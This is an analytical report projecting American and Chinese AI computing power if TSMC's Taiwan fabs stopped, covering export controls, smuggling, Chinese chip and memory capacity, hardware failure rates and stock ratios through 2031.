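Growth is slow in 2027 because new Chinese HBM mostly replaces the exhausted stockpile. A reasonable range is 0.8 to 2.5 million for 2027 and 1.5 to 5 million for 2028. The upper ends would require a good deal of Korean memory to reach China. If Taiwan's fabs stopped at the start of 2027 and TSMC's Arizona site kept running, China would make more AI computing power than the United States that year and about three-quarters as much in 2028.

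## What China would lose as well

China would also lose some computing power if TSMC stopped making chips. TSMC makes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy legally or through smugglers, and until November 2026 it made some chips that Chinese companies had designed themselves. A war would probably cut off foreign tools and materials that China's own chipmakers need. But China had less to lose by the end of 2026, because US controls and Beijing's own policy had already closed much of its access to TSMC.

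### Nvidia chips bought legally

Until January 2026 the US government refused nearly all licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. It now judges applications case by case under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, treats withdrawing the licences as a possible future policy, so they were apparently still in force then.

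Nvidia legally sold 2.2 million chips in China in 2025. If most were H20s, which do about 15% as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, together they added only about as much computing power as 330,000 H100s. The H200 is much faster, but Beijing has been slow to allow imports. The roughly 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong have already left Taiwan, so if TSMC stopped production, China would lose only later shipments.

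The licence conditions would probably end those shipments even if some H200s were still being made. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires an exporter to certify that the sale would not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips. If TSMC were lost, American customers would be waiting for every chip they could get, so no exporter could honestly make that certification.

### Chinese chips made abroad

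TSMC can't sell to Huawei, but it could make chips for some other Chinese designers. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, according to a Reuters source, several AI chip companies still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements. Samsung made chips for Baidu's Kunlun unit and for ByteDance, according to a Financial Times report cited in 박's *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (2026).

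They could do this because of exceptions in a US rule from January 2025. The rule presumes that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is an AI chip for data centers, which needs an export licence. A foundry could overcome the presumption if the US government had approved the chip's designer, or if the foundry itself or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a law firm's summary, adds that the limit for chips without HBM was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

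An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so each chip that qualified was fairly weak, but customers could still buy a lot of them. The Korean newspaper ETNews describes the worry that Chinese investors would set up companies in Southeast Asia, split an AI processor into pieces below the limit, and have Taiwanese or Korean foundries make them.

### The rules of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of that route. A designer can no longer rely on a transistor count if it or its ultimate parent is based in China, in certain other restricted countries, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer now needs government approval or a licence. The approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no company from mainland China.

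TSMC then halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a licence. The Straits Times reports that these customers can generally still use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes if the chips have no HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC also has to check customers' owners, packagers and shipping routes more closely, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in other countries.

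The halt affects phones and cars as well as AI. The affected customers include Xiaomi, which designs some of its own phone processors, and many Chinese designers of car chips, according to *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026). An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license ordinary phone chips, but that the wait for licenses could still disrupt production.

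Neither foundry has disclosed how many AI chips the halt affects, but the number can't be very large in H100-equivalents. Together, Chinese designers other than Huawei were on course to produce about 0.2 million in 2026, and SMIC made some of those. The rules could still reduce their output in 2027, because a company moving from TSMC to SMIC has to redo its chip's physical layout. The forecast of another 0.2 million that year may therefore be a little high.

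The same rules restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s at one data center or a group of linked ones. Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents, so the limit should apply to most large contracts. Data centers that already exceed it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which might let a company such as ByteDance keep some of its rented chips.

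### Beijing's own plan to leave

China's government may stop its companies from using foreign foundries even if Washington allows it. In July, *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the commerce ministry was considering a ban on foreign chip manufacturing services. The Council on Foreign Relations says the ban could cover companies including Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, and sees the proposal as a sign that Beijing already expects to build its AI industry without Taiwan.

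Draft regulations followed in the autumn. They cover AI models, agents, chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). If Beijing treated sending a design to a foreign foundry as an export of chip-design technology, the regulations could work much like a ban.

### Why earlier cuts make a later loss smaller

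Losing TSMC would reduce China's supply of AI chips by less if export controls had already blocked some of the chips TSMC makes for it. Suppose that with TSMC running, China would add 3 million H100-equivalents in a year, 1.3 million made at home and 1.7 million made by TSMC. Losing TSMC would reduce that total by 57%. If export controls had already stopped 1.2 million of the TSMC-made chips, China would be adding 1.8 million, and losing TSMC would reduce that by only 0.5 million, or 28%.

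China adds 1.3 million after the loss whether export controls are tight or loose. Without the loss, tight controls leave China with fewer chips and the United States with a larger lead. Losing TSMC therefore reduces the American lead by more, compared with not losing it, when the controls are tight. If the controls began well before the loss, China would also have a smaller stock of chips on the day TSMC stopped. An estimate should assume the controls in force on that day both with and without the loss. Otherwise it may attribute to the loss of TSMC an effect that export controls had already had.

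If TSMC is not lost, China's computing power will depend heavily on American controls. Rhodium Group expects the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 to be 7 times the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent, if Washington lets them rent chips through American cloud companies. It expects the ratio to be 12 if Washington enforces its limits on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. If the American stock is about the same in both scenarios, the tougher policy leaves Chinese companies with about 40% less computing power.

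These cuts could also make a war slightly more likely. Some people call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" because China would hurt itself by attacking the source of its own chips. An article in Lawfare suggests that export controls may be weakening that protection. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* doubts that the shield was ever strong, since Beijing wants unification more than it wants to avoid the economic cost. It does accept that the cost discourages an attack to some extent. That cost is lower if China has already learned to do without TSMC.

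### What was left to lose

The table gives estimates of how much computing power TSMC would have added inside China in 2027, in millions of H100-equivalents. The central figures are guesses based on the sizes above and on smuggling of perhaps 0.7 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

| Source | Range | Central guess |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought legally | 0–0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chinese designs made by TSMC | 0–0.1 | 0 |
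| Smuggled chips | 0.3–0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **0.3–1.6** | **0.7** |

China's own factories should produce about 1.3 million in the same year, so losing TSMC would cut China's new supply by about a third. The United States, which added about 22 million in 2026, would at first lose nearly all of its new supply.

Even a third may be too much. Smugglers could still buy used chips or divert them from warehouses, and a shortage would raise the price they could charge. But owners would guard their chips more carefully, and Washington has begun to act against the middlemen. Rhodium Group notes that in November it put Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the missing chips, on a trade blacklist along with six other Southeast Asian entities.

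The table leaves out the chips Chinese companies rent because they are outside China. By one forecast, these companies would have rented another 1.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If American and allied governments cut off those rentals in a war, Chinese AI companies would lose more computing power from the cutoff than from the end of TSMC's shipments.

### Phones and AI chips at SMIC

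The November rules already push some Chinese phone and computer companies to SMIC, and losing TSMC would push many more. For example, TSMC can still make MediaTek's processors for Chinese phones because MediaTek is an approved designer under the rules. If TSMC stopped production, Chinese phone companies would lose those processors too.

A rough calculation shows how strained SMIC's capacity could become. It assumes the yields used earlier, 70% for phone processors and 35% for AI dies, and adds 100 million phone processors a year for brands other than Huawei, enough for only about a third of the phones sold in China.

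| Use | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| AI chips worth 1.3 million H100-equivalents a year | 11,000 |
| 50 million Huawei phone processors a year | 13,500 |
| 100 million other phone processors a year | 27,000 |
| **Total** | **51,500** |

SMIC can probably start between 20,000 and 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below. At the top of that range, it could just about meet all the demand in the table, which doesn't yet include processors for cars, PCs and ordinary servers. In the middle of the range, it would have to turn away many phone makers or make fewer AI chips.

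Beijing could settle the matter by giving AI chips priority. Over a year, 1,000 wafers a month can yield about 115,000 H100-equivalents or 3.7 million phone processors, so protecting the AI chips in the table would mean making about 41 million fewer phones. That would hurt, but a government at war could probably accept it. AI chips would be more likely to lose out if SMIC sold its capacity to the highest bidder. The Ascend 950PR would be the most vulnerable, because it doesn't use HBM and its production depends mainly on getting wafers.

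SMIC couldn't help the displaced companies quickly, because they would first have to redesign their processors, and SMIC would then need its usual eight months to make them. The worst competition might not come until a year or two after the loss.

### Foreign tools, parts and chemicals

SMIC and CXMT depend on many of the same American, Dutch and Japanese equipment makers as TSMC, and on the same photoresists (light-sensitive coatings), which come mostly from Japan. CXMT needs extra equipment to make the vertical connections in HBM and bond the stacked chips together.

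China has already lost part of this supply. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment since 2022 and barred Americans from servicing advanced Chinese fabs. In December 2024, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule extended the controls to more equipment and clarified how they apply to the keys that unlock some software. SMIC has nevertheless kept its 7-nanometre lines running. That could be harder in a war, because Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea might block even the sales of older machines, parts and materials that they still allow.

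How quickly this would reduce output depends on what ran out. A ban on new machines would mostly slow growth. It would affect CXMT more than SMIC, because SMIC can already make far more AI dies than China has memory for. CXMT was due to reach 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 two years later. If it stayed at 30,000, the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2028 would equal about 0.5 million H100s instead of 1 million. Other designers would also lose about half of their expected output. China's total for 2028 would fall from 2.3 million H100-equivalents to about 1.6 million, roughly half of what the United States might add that year with TSMC's Arizona fab still running. Machines that CXMT had already received but not yet installed would reduce the loss.

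Running out of parts or chemicals would be worse, because it could stop machines that already work. The lasers in DUV lithography machines contain parts that wear out with use, and SMIC's multipatterning wears them out faster because each wafer needs more exposures. Photoresists usually keep for only months, which limits how much a company can stockpile.

If a fab has m months of a material in store, and Chinese suppliers can provide a share s of what it uses, the store lasts

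m / (1 − s)

months at full output. After that, output falls to the share that Chinese suppliers can support.

| Stores at the start | No Chinese supply | Half from China | Three-quarters from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

How long SMIC and CXMT could keep running normally depends on which item runs out first. Chinese companies have already stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, so six to twelve months' supply of parts and chemicals that store well seems plausible. If Chinese suppliers could provide half of the scarcest item, the two companies might run normally for one to two years and then at half speed. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of either company's stocks, and better figures could replace them.

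Chinese fabs running at half speed might still make enough chips for AI. The AI chips in the table above would take 11,000 wafers a month, about a quarter of SMIC's capacity if it can process 40,000 a month. HBM would take about 12% of the 257,000 wafers a month that CXMT was expected to process. The government could therefore give the remaining materials to AI production and make the cuts in phone chips and ordinary memory. That wouldn't work if an essential part had no Chinese substitute, because output would stop when the last one wore out.

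Losing access to American design software would be a less urgent problem, because SMIC doesn't need it to keep making a chip whose layout is finished. But Huawei and other designers would have trouble developing new chips if their licences expired and Chinese programs couldn't do the same work. The damage would appear in chips due around 2028 or later.

If China captured Taiwan's fabs, it might get some of these things from them. TSMC owns many DUV machines, and even a fab that couldn't run could supply SMIC with spare parts and chemicals. A model in which captured fabs produce no chips should still account for what SMIC could take from them.

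### Why China's economy is more exposed

China's economy depends more on foreign chips than America's does, even though American AI depends more on TSMC. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a study by Daniel Carey, *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US*, which estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Carey traced chips through input-output tables to model two events, a shock to Taiwan and a broader decoupling of supply chains.

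An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry. If f is the value of finished goods that people buy, and A lists the inputs each industry needs per dollar of output, then the total production needed is

f + Af + A²f + …

The first term is the finished goods, the second is their direct inputs, the third is the inputs to those inputs, and so on. Suppose a carmaker spends 1 cent of each dollar on chips and 3 cents on electronic parts, and the makers of those parts spend a fifth of their revenue on chips. The carmaker then depends on 1.6 cents of chips per dollar, 1 cent bought directly and 0.6 cents through the parts.

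Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Hidden Exposure*, used input-output tables to show that American dependence on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, is much larger than ordinary trade statistics suggest. Older tables were less useful for studying chips because they grouped chips with computers and other electronics. The OECD paper *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* uses newer tables that list chips separately.

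China's higher exposure makes sense because its factories put foreign chips into so many phones, computers and other products. But this exposure is a poor measure of the effect on AI. A missing $4 controller can hold up a car, so $40,000 worth of them could hold up 10,000 cars. The same money buys one Nvidia B300. Losing the B300 would do much less economic damage than losing the controllers, but it would remove more AI computing power.

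Economic exposure also measures disruption to the supply of new chips, while AI companies can keep using chips they bought years ago. An input-output table shows how industries normally use chips, but a government might share them out differently in an emergency. China could lose far more of its industrial output than the United States and still lose a smaller share of its new AI chips.

The 2.7 figure is still useful for judging whether Beijing would risk a war and how much money it would have for data centers afterwards. It should not be used to scale down estimates of China's chip production, because it mostly reflects damage to industries that don't make or use AI chips.

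## Projecting the two stocks over several years

If TSMC stopped at the start of 2027, the United States would have about 36 million H100-equivalents and China about 5 million. China would then add about 1.3 million in the first year and 2.3 million a year after that, while the United States would at first add almost nothing. Because the American stock is so large, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall fairly slowly, from 7.2 to about 4.5 after two years if TSMC's Arizona site survived. How far it recovered after that would depend mostly on how soon American plants could package chips and how much memory China could make.

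### The formula

If the United States starts with a stock U and adds u each year, while China starts with C and adds c, the compute ratio after t years is

(U + ut) / (C + ct)

The ratio falls if u/c is lower than U/C and rises if it is higher. With stocks of 36 million and 5 million, the United States must add at least 7.2 H100-equivalents for every one China adds to keep its relative lead from shrinking. Over time the original stocks matter less and the ratio approaches u/c.

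The table uses a round Chinese inflow of 1 million a year.

| US inflow per year | Ratio after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Eventually approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 7.2 million | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 13 million | 8.2 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 13 |

The break-even inflow is therefore 7.2 million H100-equivalents a year. At 52 per wafer, that takes about 11,500 wafers a month, or 15,000 at a more cautious 40 per wafer. These wafer counts apply only to chips like Nvidia's Blackwell because, as Epoch AI notes, AI chips can need very different amounts of silicon and packaging depending on their die size, design and yield. An inflow of 13 million a year is roughly what TSMC's first Arizona fab could supply if it made only AI chips and all of them were packaged.

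An assumed inflow of one million a year is too low for China, which is expected to produce 1.3 million in 2027 and 2.3 million in 2028. Those figures raise the break-even American inflow to 9.4 million and then 16.6 million. When inflows change from year to year, the totals added so far replace ut and ct in the same test. The ratio is lower than at the start if the American total divided by the Chinese total is below 7.2.

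After a loss, the Arizona fab might process 15,000 AI wafers a month in 2027. That would yield enough dies for almost exactly the 9.4 million H100-equivalents needed to hold the ratio steady that year. The ratio would still fall because nobody in the United States could yet turn those dies into finished chips.

### How failures and retirement change the result

Chips also break, and owners switch off old ones. Suppose both countries lose the same share δ of their chips each year. If neither adds any, both stocks shrink in proportion and the ratio doesn't change. If they do add chips, the ratio becomes

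(U + uT) / (C + cT), where T = (e^(δt) − 1) / δ

T is always larger than t. At a loss rate of 5% a year, three years of production shift the ratio as much as 3.24 years would if chips lasted forever. At 30%, they shift it as much as 4.9 years would. Losses therefore speed up the ratio's movement in either direction, but they don't change the break-even inflow. With no American inflow and a Chinese inflow of 1 million, the ratio after three years is 4.5 without losses, 4.4 at 5% and 3.6 at 30%.

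A rate of 30% is almost certainly too high. It comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, which based it on the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *GATE* reports that Titan's graphics processors (GPUs) lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and converts this to a yearly failure rate of about 30%. But that average leaves out the GPUs that didn't fail. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the same machine, counted 4,220 first failures among 19,319 GPUs over nearly seven years, so 78% had no recorded failure. If every GPU had served the full seven years, the failure rate would be about 3.5% a year. If the average GPU served only three years, because Titan's operators replaced many of them, the rate would be about 8%.

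The figures for newer chips are similar. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions in 54 days and faulty HBM caused 72, according to Data Center Dynamics. At that pace, about 9% of the chips would cause an interruption each year. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives a higher rate of one failure per 50,000 hours, or 17.5% a year. That rate probably includes failures outside the chip, since counting all 419 of Meta's unexpected interruptions, including network faults, gives almost the same result. Many of these interruptions end with a restart or a repair, so the share of chips lost for good must be lower than 9%. An annual loss of 5% seems a reasonable central estimate. The United States would then need to add 1.8 million H100-equivalents a year to keep its stock at 36 million.

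Losing TSMC could raise the rate, though, because repairs depend on spare parts, and many server parts come from Taiwan. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites IBM as seeing hardware failures of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, many of which the vendor had to repair. If one in ten of those faults became permanent for lack of parts, that alone would remove 2–6% of the hardware a year. China might lose less, because it makes more of its own server parts and already runs its smuggled Nvidia chips without official repairs. But Huawei's very large systems contain more switches and optical links that can fail.

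Operators also need spare chips to cover for broken ones. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of errors on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois and estimated that large systems would need 5–20% more capacity than their workload requires. If both countries needed the same margin, the ratio of usable computing power would still be 7.2. If China needed 20% and the United States 5%, the ratio would be 8.2.

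Retirement, unlike failure, happens when the owner chooses. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta write off their AI hardware over five or six years, and relays an argument that the hardware's economic life is much shorter. A chip's economic life ends when its revenue no longer covers its costs, usually because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Epoch AI found that recent chip designs were last used to train a frontier model (one of the ten largest at the time) a median of 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years.

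None of these figures is likely to apply directly in a world without TSMC. If new chips were scarce, computing would cost more, so owners would have good reason to keep old chips running and might put idle ones to work. Fortune (2025) describes a proposal to link unused processors in homes, offices, universities and crypto-mining servers. Such a network would be slower than a data center but might be worthwhile in a shortage.

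Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its estimates because they have little effect while the stock is growing so fast. That is reasonable today, since at growth of 2.5-fold a year, 60% of chips are less than a year old and 84% are less than two. But if the United States lost TSMC, its stock would stop growing and start to age. If every chip lasted exactly five years, the United States would lose only 16% of its 2026 stock by the end of 2029, but 40% by the end of 2030 and all of it by the end of 2031. A projection can therefore safely ignore retirements for about three years, but doing so for five is risky.

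### What would have happened without the loss

Estimating the effect of losing TSMC also requires projecting how AI computing power would grow without that loss. World sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips arrive. It forecasts that Nvidia's output will grow a little more slowly than the 2.5-fold trend, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1-fold a year.

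At that pace, American additions would grow from 22 million in 2026 to 46 million in 2027 and 96 million in 2028. The projection below then holds them at 96 million a year, a cautious assumption under which the American stock grows by 26% in 2031.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects a similar slowdown for different reasons. It measures computing power by the electricity that data centers can use, which it projects will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 in 2031. Shortages, mainly of EUV machines, reduce yearly growth from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold at the end of the forecast. Chips will presumably become more efficient, so computing power measured in H100-equivalents would grow faster.

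China's path depends on how much HBM its memory makers can produce. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could reasonably have ten times as much HBM capacity by 2030 as at the end of 2026. Epoch's optimistic scenario of 18-fold growth gives Huawei 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, so tenfold growth suggests about 8 million. The no-loss path uses 4.3 million for 2029 and 8 million each for 2030 and 2031. It also adds chips China would buy or smuggle from TSMC's customers, at 0.7 million in 2027 and 1.5 million in each later year. This additional supply keeps pace with American growth until 2028.

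Under these assumptions, the ratio rises from 7.2 to 16.5 after three years and then slips to 13.1 after five, as Chinese production grows and American additions level off. Europe 2031 forecasts that the United States will have a little under 70% of the world's computing power in 2031 and China about 15%, a ratio of only 4.7. The two forecasts are closer than they look because Europe 2031's ratio is in gigawatts, and Chinese hardware uses more electricity for the same work. By its figures, China has about 11.5% of the world's computing power in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. If that difference in efficiency persisted, a ratio of 4.7 in gigawatts would be about 11.5 in H100-equivalents.

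But the forecasts differ on whether the American lead will grow or narrow. With China at 5%, today's ratio would be about 14, so Europe 2031 in effect forecasts that the lead will narrow somewhat even if TSMC keeps producing. The 5% figure appears to leave out smuggled chips, as does Epoch AI's estimate of what Chinese companies own. Counting those chips lowers today's ratio and makes a later fall less likely. Even so, the American lead is not certain to grow if TSMC keeps producing.

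### The four cases

For the war cases, the central assumption is that China makes 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 2.3 million in every later year. This is a compromise, because a cut-off of foreign tools could hold production to about 1.6 million, while continued imports could raise it to 8 million by 2030.

The American figures combine Arizona's expected output with chips from Intel and Samsung. Arizona supplies 3.1 million chips in 2028, 11.2 million in 2029 and 18.7 million a year from 2030, when American plants can package everything the Arizona plants make. Intel and Samsung add 6 million in 2029 and, by a rough guess, 12 million a year after that. If all TSMC production is lost, only the Intel and Samsung chips remain.

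| Millions of H100-equivalents added | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, no loss | 46 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| US, Taiwan's fabs lost | 0 | 3.1 | 17.2 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| US, all TSMC production lost | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| China, no loss | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| China, war | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

A short interruption delays everything TSMC makes by seven months, for both countries, while China's own factories keep growing as they would have anyway. The next table includes two versions of capture. In one, the seized fabs make nothing. In the other, from 2028 they run at a tenth of TSMC's 2026 output and China keeps every chip, which gives it another 3 million H100-equivalents a year. The second version is generous to China, because those chips would also require HBM, which China doesn't have to spare. No chips fail or retire in this table.

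| Case | Ratio after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Difference after 5 years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 11.7 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 430 |
| Short interruption | 8.4 | 13.9 | 11.8 | 375 |
| Taiwan's fabs lost | 5.7 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 102 |
| All TSMC production lost | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 51 |
| Fabs captured, nothing runs | 5.7 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 102 |
| Fabs captured, a tenth runs | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 90 |

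A blockade hardly changes the long-run balance. The ratio of the US stock to China's drops to about 6.3 by the time production restarts, then passes 7.2 again within about three months. After three years, the US lead is well above today's, though 16% smaller than it would have been without the blockade.

If Taiwan's fabs are lost, the ratio falls to a low of about 4.5 at the end of 2028. It recovers as packaging plants open and returns to 7.2 during 2031. Most of the harm to the American lead is therefore lost growth. Five years after the loss, the ratio is slightly higher than today but little more than half of what it would have been had the fabs survived.

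Losing all TSMC production is worse mainly because Intel and Samsung start late and make less. The ratio stays near 4 from 2028 onwards. Even in this case, the difference between the stocks after five years is larger than today's 31 million, because the United States eventually adds more chips each year than China does.

Equal failure rates barely alter these results. If both countries lost 5% of their chips a year, the ratio without Taiwan's fabs would change by less than 1% after three years and by about 3% after five. Unequal rates matter more. If the United States lost 10% of its chips a year and China 5%, the ratio after three years would be 4.6 instead of 5.2. With the rates reversed, it would be 5.7. A strict five-year lifetime would lower the ratio most if all TSMC production were lost. Both countries would then have only their new chips left at the end of 2031, and the ratio would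 be 2.9.

### When the stocks could meet

At its present pace of 1 million H100-equivalents a year, China would need 31 years to match the American stock, even if the United States never added another chip. At the rates assumed for a war, China would need until late 2040.

That date comes much sooner under the optimistic forecast for Chinese memory. If production rises from 2.3 million H100-equivalents in 2028 to 5.9 million in 2029 and 15 million (the middle of Epoch AI's range) in 2030, China would have 29.5 million at the end of 2030 and would reach 36 million around the middle of 2031. If it produced 12 million in 2030, it would reach 36 million late in 2031, and if it produced 18 million, it would do so early that year.

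That date depends on two extreme assumptions both holding. The United States would have to add nothing to its stock for more than four years, although Intel already has fabs and packaging lines there. China's memory makers would have to expand 18-fold during or after a war that would probably cut them off from foreign equipment. If China grew at the optimistic rate but the United States kept TSMC's Arizona fabs and brought in Intel and Samsung, the ratio at the end of 2031 would be about 2.6. If all TSMC production were lost, including Arizona, it would be about 1.5.

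China's output could also jump if it obtained more foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make roughly 11 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied, but considers this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion. Cost might be less of an obstacle after the loss of Taiwan's fabs, but SMIC's capacity would still limit production to at most about 6.9 million a year. If China made that many each year from 2028, the ratio without Taiwan's fabs would be 2.8 after three years.

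### Which inputs could reverse the answer

The next table changes one input at a time, assuming that Taiwan's fabs are lost and Arizona's survive. The answer reverses if the change moves the later ratio from below the starting ratio to above it, or from above to below.

| Change | Starting ratio | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Chinese stock of 4 million | 9.0 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
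| Chinese stock of 2.5 million | 14.4 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Chinese stock of 7.5 million | 4.8 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| World total of 70 million | 7.2 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 40 H100-equivalents per wafer instead of 52 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| No chips from Intel or Samsung | 7.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| All Arizona dies packaged from the start | 7.2 | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| Chinese output of 0.8 million, then 1.5 million a year | 7.2 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
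| Chinese output of 2.5 million, then 5 million a year | 7.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Chinese output stops after 2027 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 18.7 |

Uncertainty about the starting stocks does not change the direction in which the ratio has moved after three years. It falls in both the 2.5 million row, which applies the 5% share that excludes smuggled chips, and the 7.5 million row, which allows for heavy smuggling. An error in the world total matters even less, although the high end of most of Epoch AI's sales estimates is about twice the low end.

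Only two changes in the table would keep the ratio from falling over three years. It would hold if American plants could package about nine-tenths of Arizona's dies from the first day. Nobody expects that before 2028, but a government could make it possible by building the plants in advance. The ratio would rise if Chinese production stopped because an essential foreign part ran out.

The five-year result is much less certain. The central estimate ends only just above its starting point, and several reasonable changes to the assumptions would put it below. The figures for 2030 and 2031 also rest on guesses about factories that companies have barely begun to build. An analyst who has to give one answer could say that the ratio would probably fall for about two years and stay below today's level for at least three, without predicting whether it would be above or below that level in 2031.

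A much firmer conclusion is that losing Taiwan's fabs would reduce the American lead relative to the no-loss path. Three years after the loss, the ratio is 5.2, against 16.5 if TSMC had kept producing. For the loss not to reduce the lead, China would have had to obtain about 40 million H100-equivalents made by TSMC over those three years, around eleven times the amount assumed here. Export controls make that very unlikely.

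The effect also depends on when the loss happens. If Taiwan's fabs stopped at the start of 2030 instead, the United States would by then have 274 million H100-equivalents on the no-loss path and China 16.6 million, a ratio of 16.5. More American production would survive, but with China producing 4.3 million a year, the United States would have to add 71 million a year to keep that ratio. If it added only Arizona's 18.7 million a year, the ratio would fall by about a third over three years, to about 11, which is still higher than it is now.

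### Common errors

Most mistakes in this kind of estimate come from putting together two numbers that measure different things.

- Comparing a stock with an inflow. China would make more AI computing power than the United States in 2027 if Taiwan's fabs were lost, but it would still own only 6.3 million H100-equivalents against 36 million. In the same way, Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power a year as Huawei, but the United States doesn't own 25 times as much as China.
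- Treating Nvidia's output as American. The 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026 go to customers all over the world, while the American inflow of 22 million also includes chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.
- Mixing gigawatts and H100-equivalents. China's share of the world's computing power is more than twice as large in gigawatts.
- Mixing chips sold with chips running. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were operating perhaps 16 million, assuming a delay of one quarter. Counting running chips for the United States and sold chips for China would cut the ratio from 7.2 to about 5.8. The number of running chips would also keep rising for some months after TSMC stopped, which could make the loss look harmless.
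- Measuring the effect of the loss from today's ratio. If Taiwan's fabs were lost, the five-year ratio of 7.6 would look harmless beside today's 7.2, but not beside the 13.1 expected without the loss.

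## From computing power to the capability of AI models

If Taiwan's fabs stopped, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would fall from 7.2 to about 5.2 in three years, but Chinese AI models would not necessarily get closer to American ones. In late 2026 the capability gap, the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, was probably four to six months, even though the United States had about seven times as much computing power. The gap also depends on better algorithms, what developers learn from their rivals, and how much AI research AI can do itself. If the fabs stopped, some of these factors would narrow the gap and others would widen it.

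### Why a seventh of the chips can be enough

Training one leading model takes only a small part of a country's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that speed, 100,000 H100s, or 2% of China's estimated stock, could repeat the run in about five months.

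RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still build a flagship product, but it makes fewer units, each at a higher cost, and has less room to try new designs. Similarly, a country short of chips will have fewer leading AI companies, and they will train fewer models at once and serve fewer customers. All of this may happen before the quality of the country's best model declines.

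However, China can't count on using all 5 million H100-equivalents for training. They are spread over many sites, and DeepSeek had to give up training on Huawei's chips. A large cluster also needs far more chips if they are Huawei's rather than Nvidia's, and RAND notes that this makes the work harder to divide. China's shortage will matter more if training runs keep growing.

### Measuring the gap

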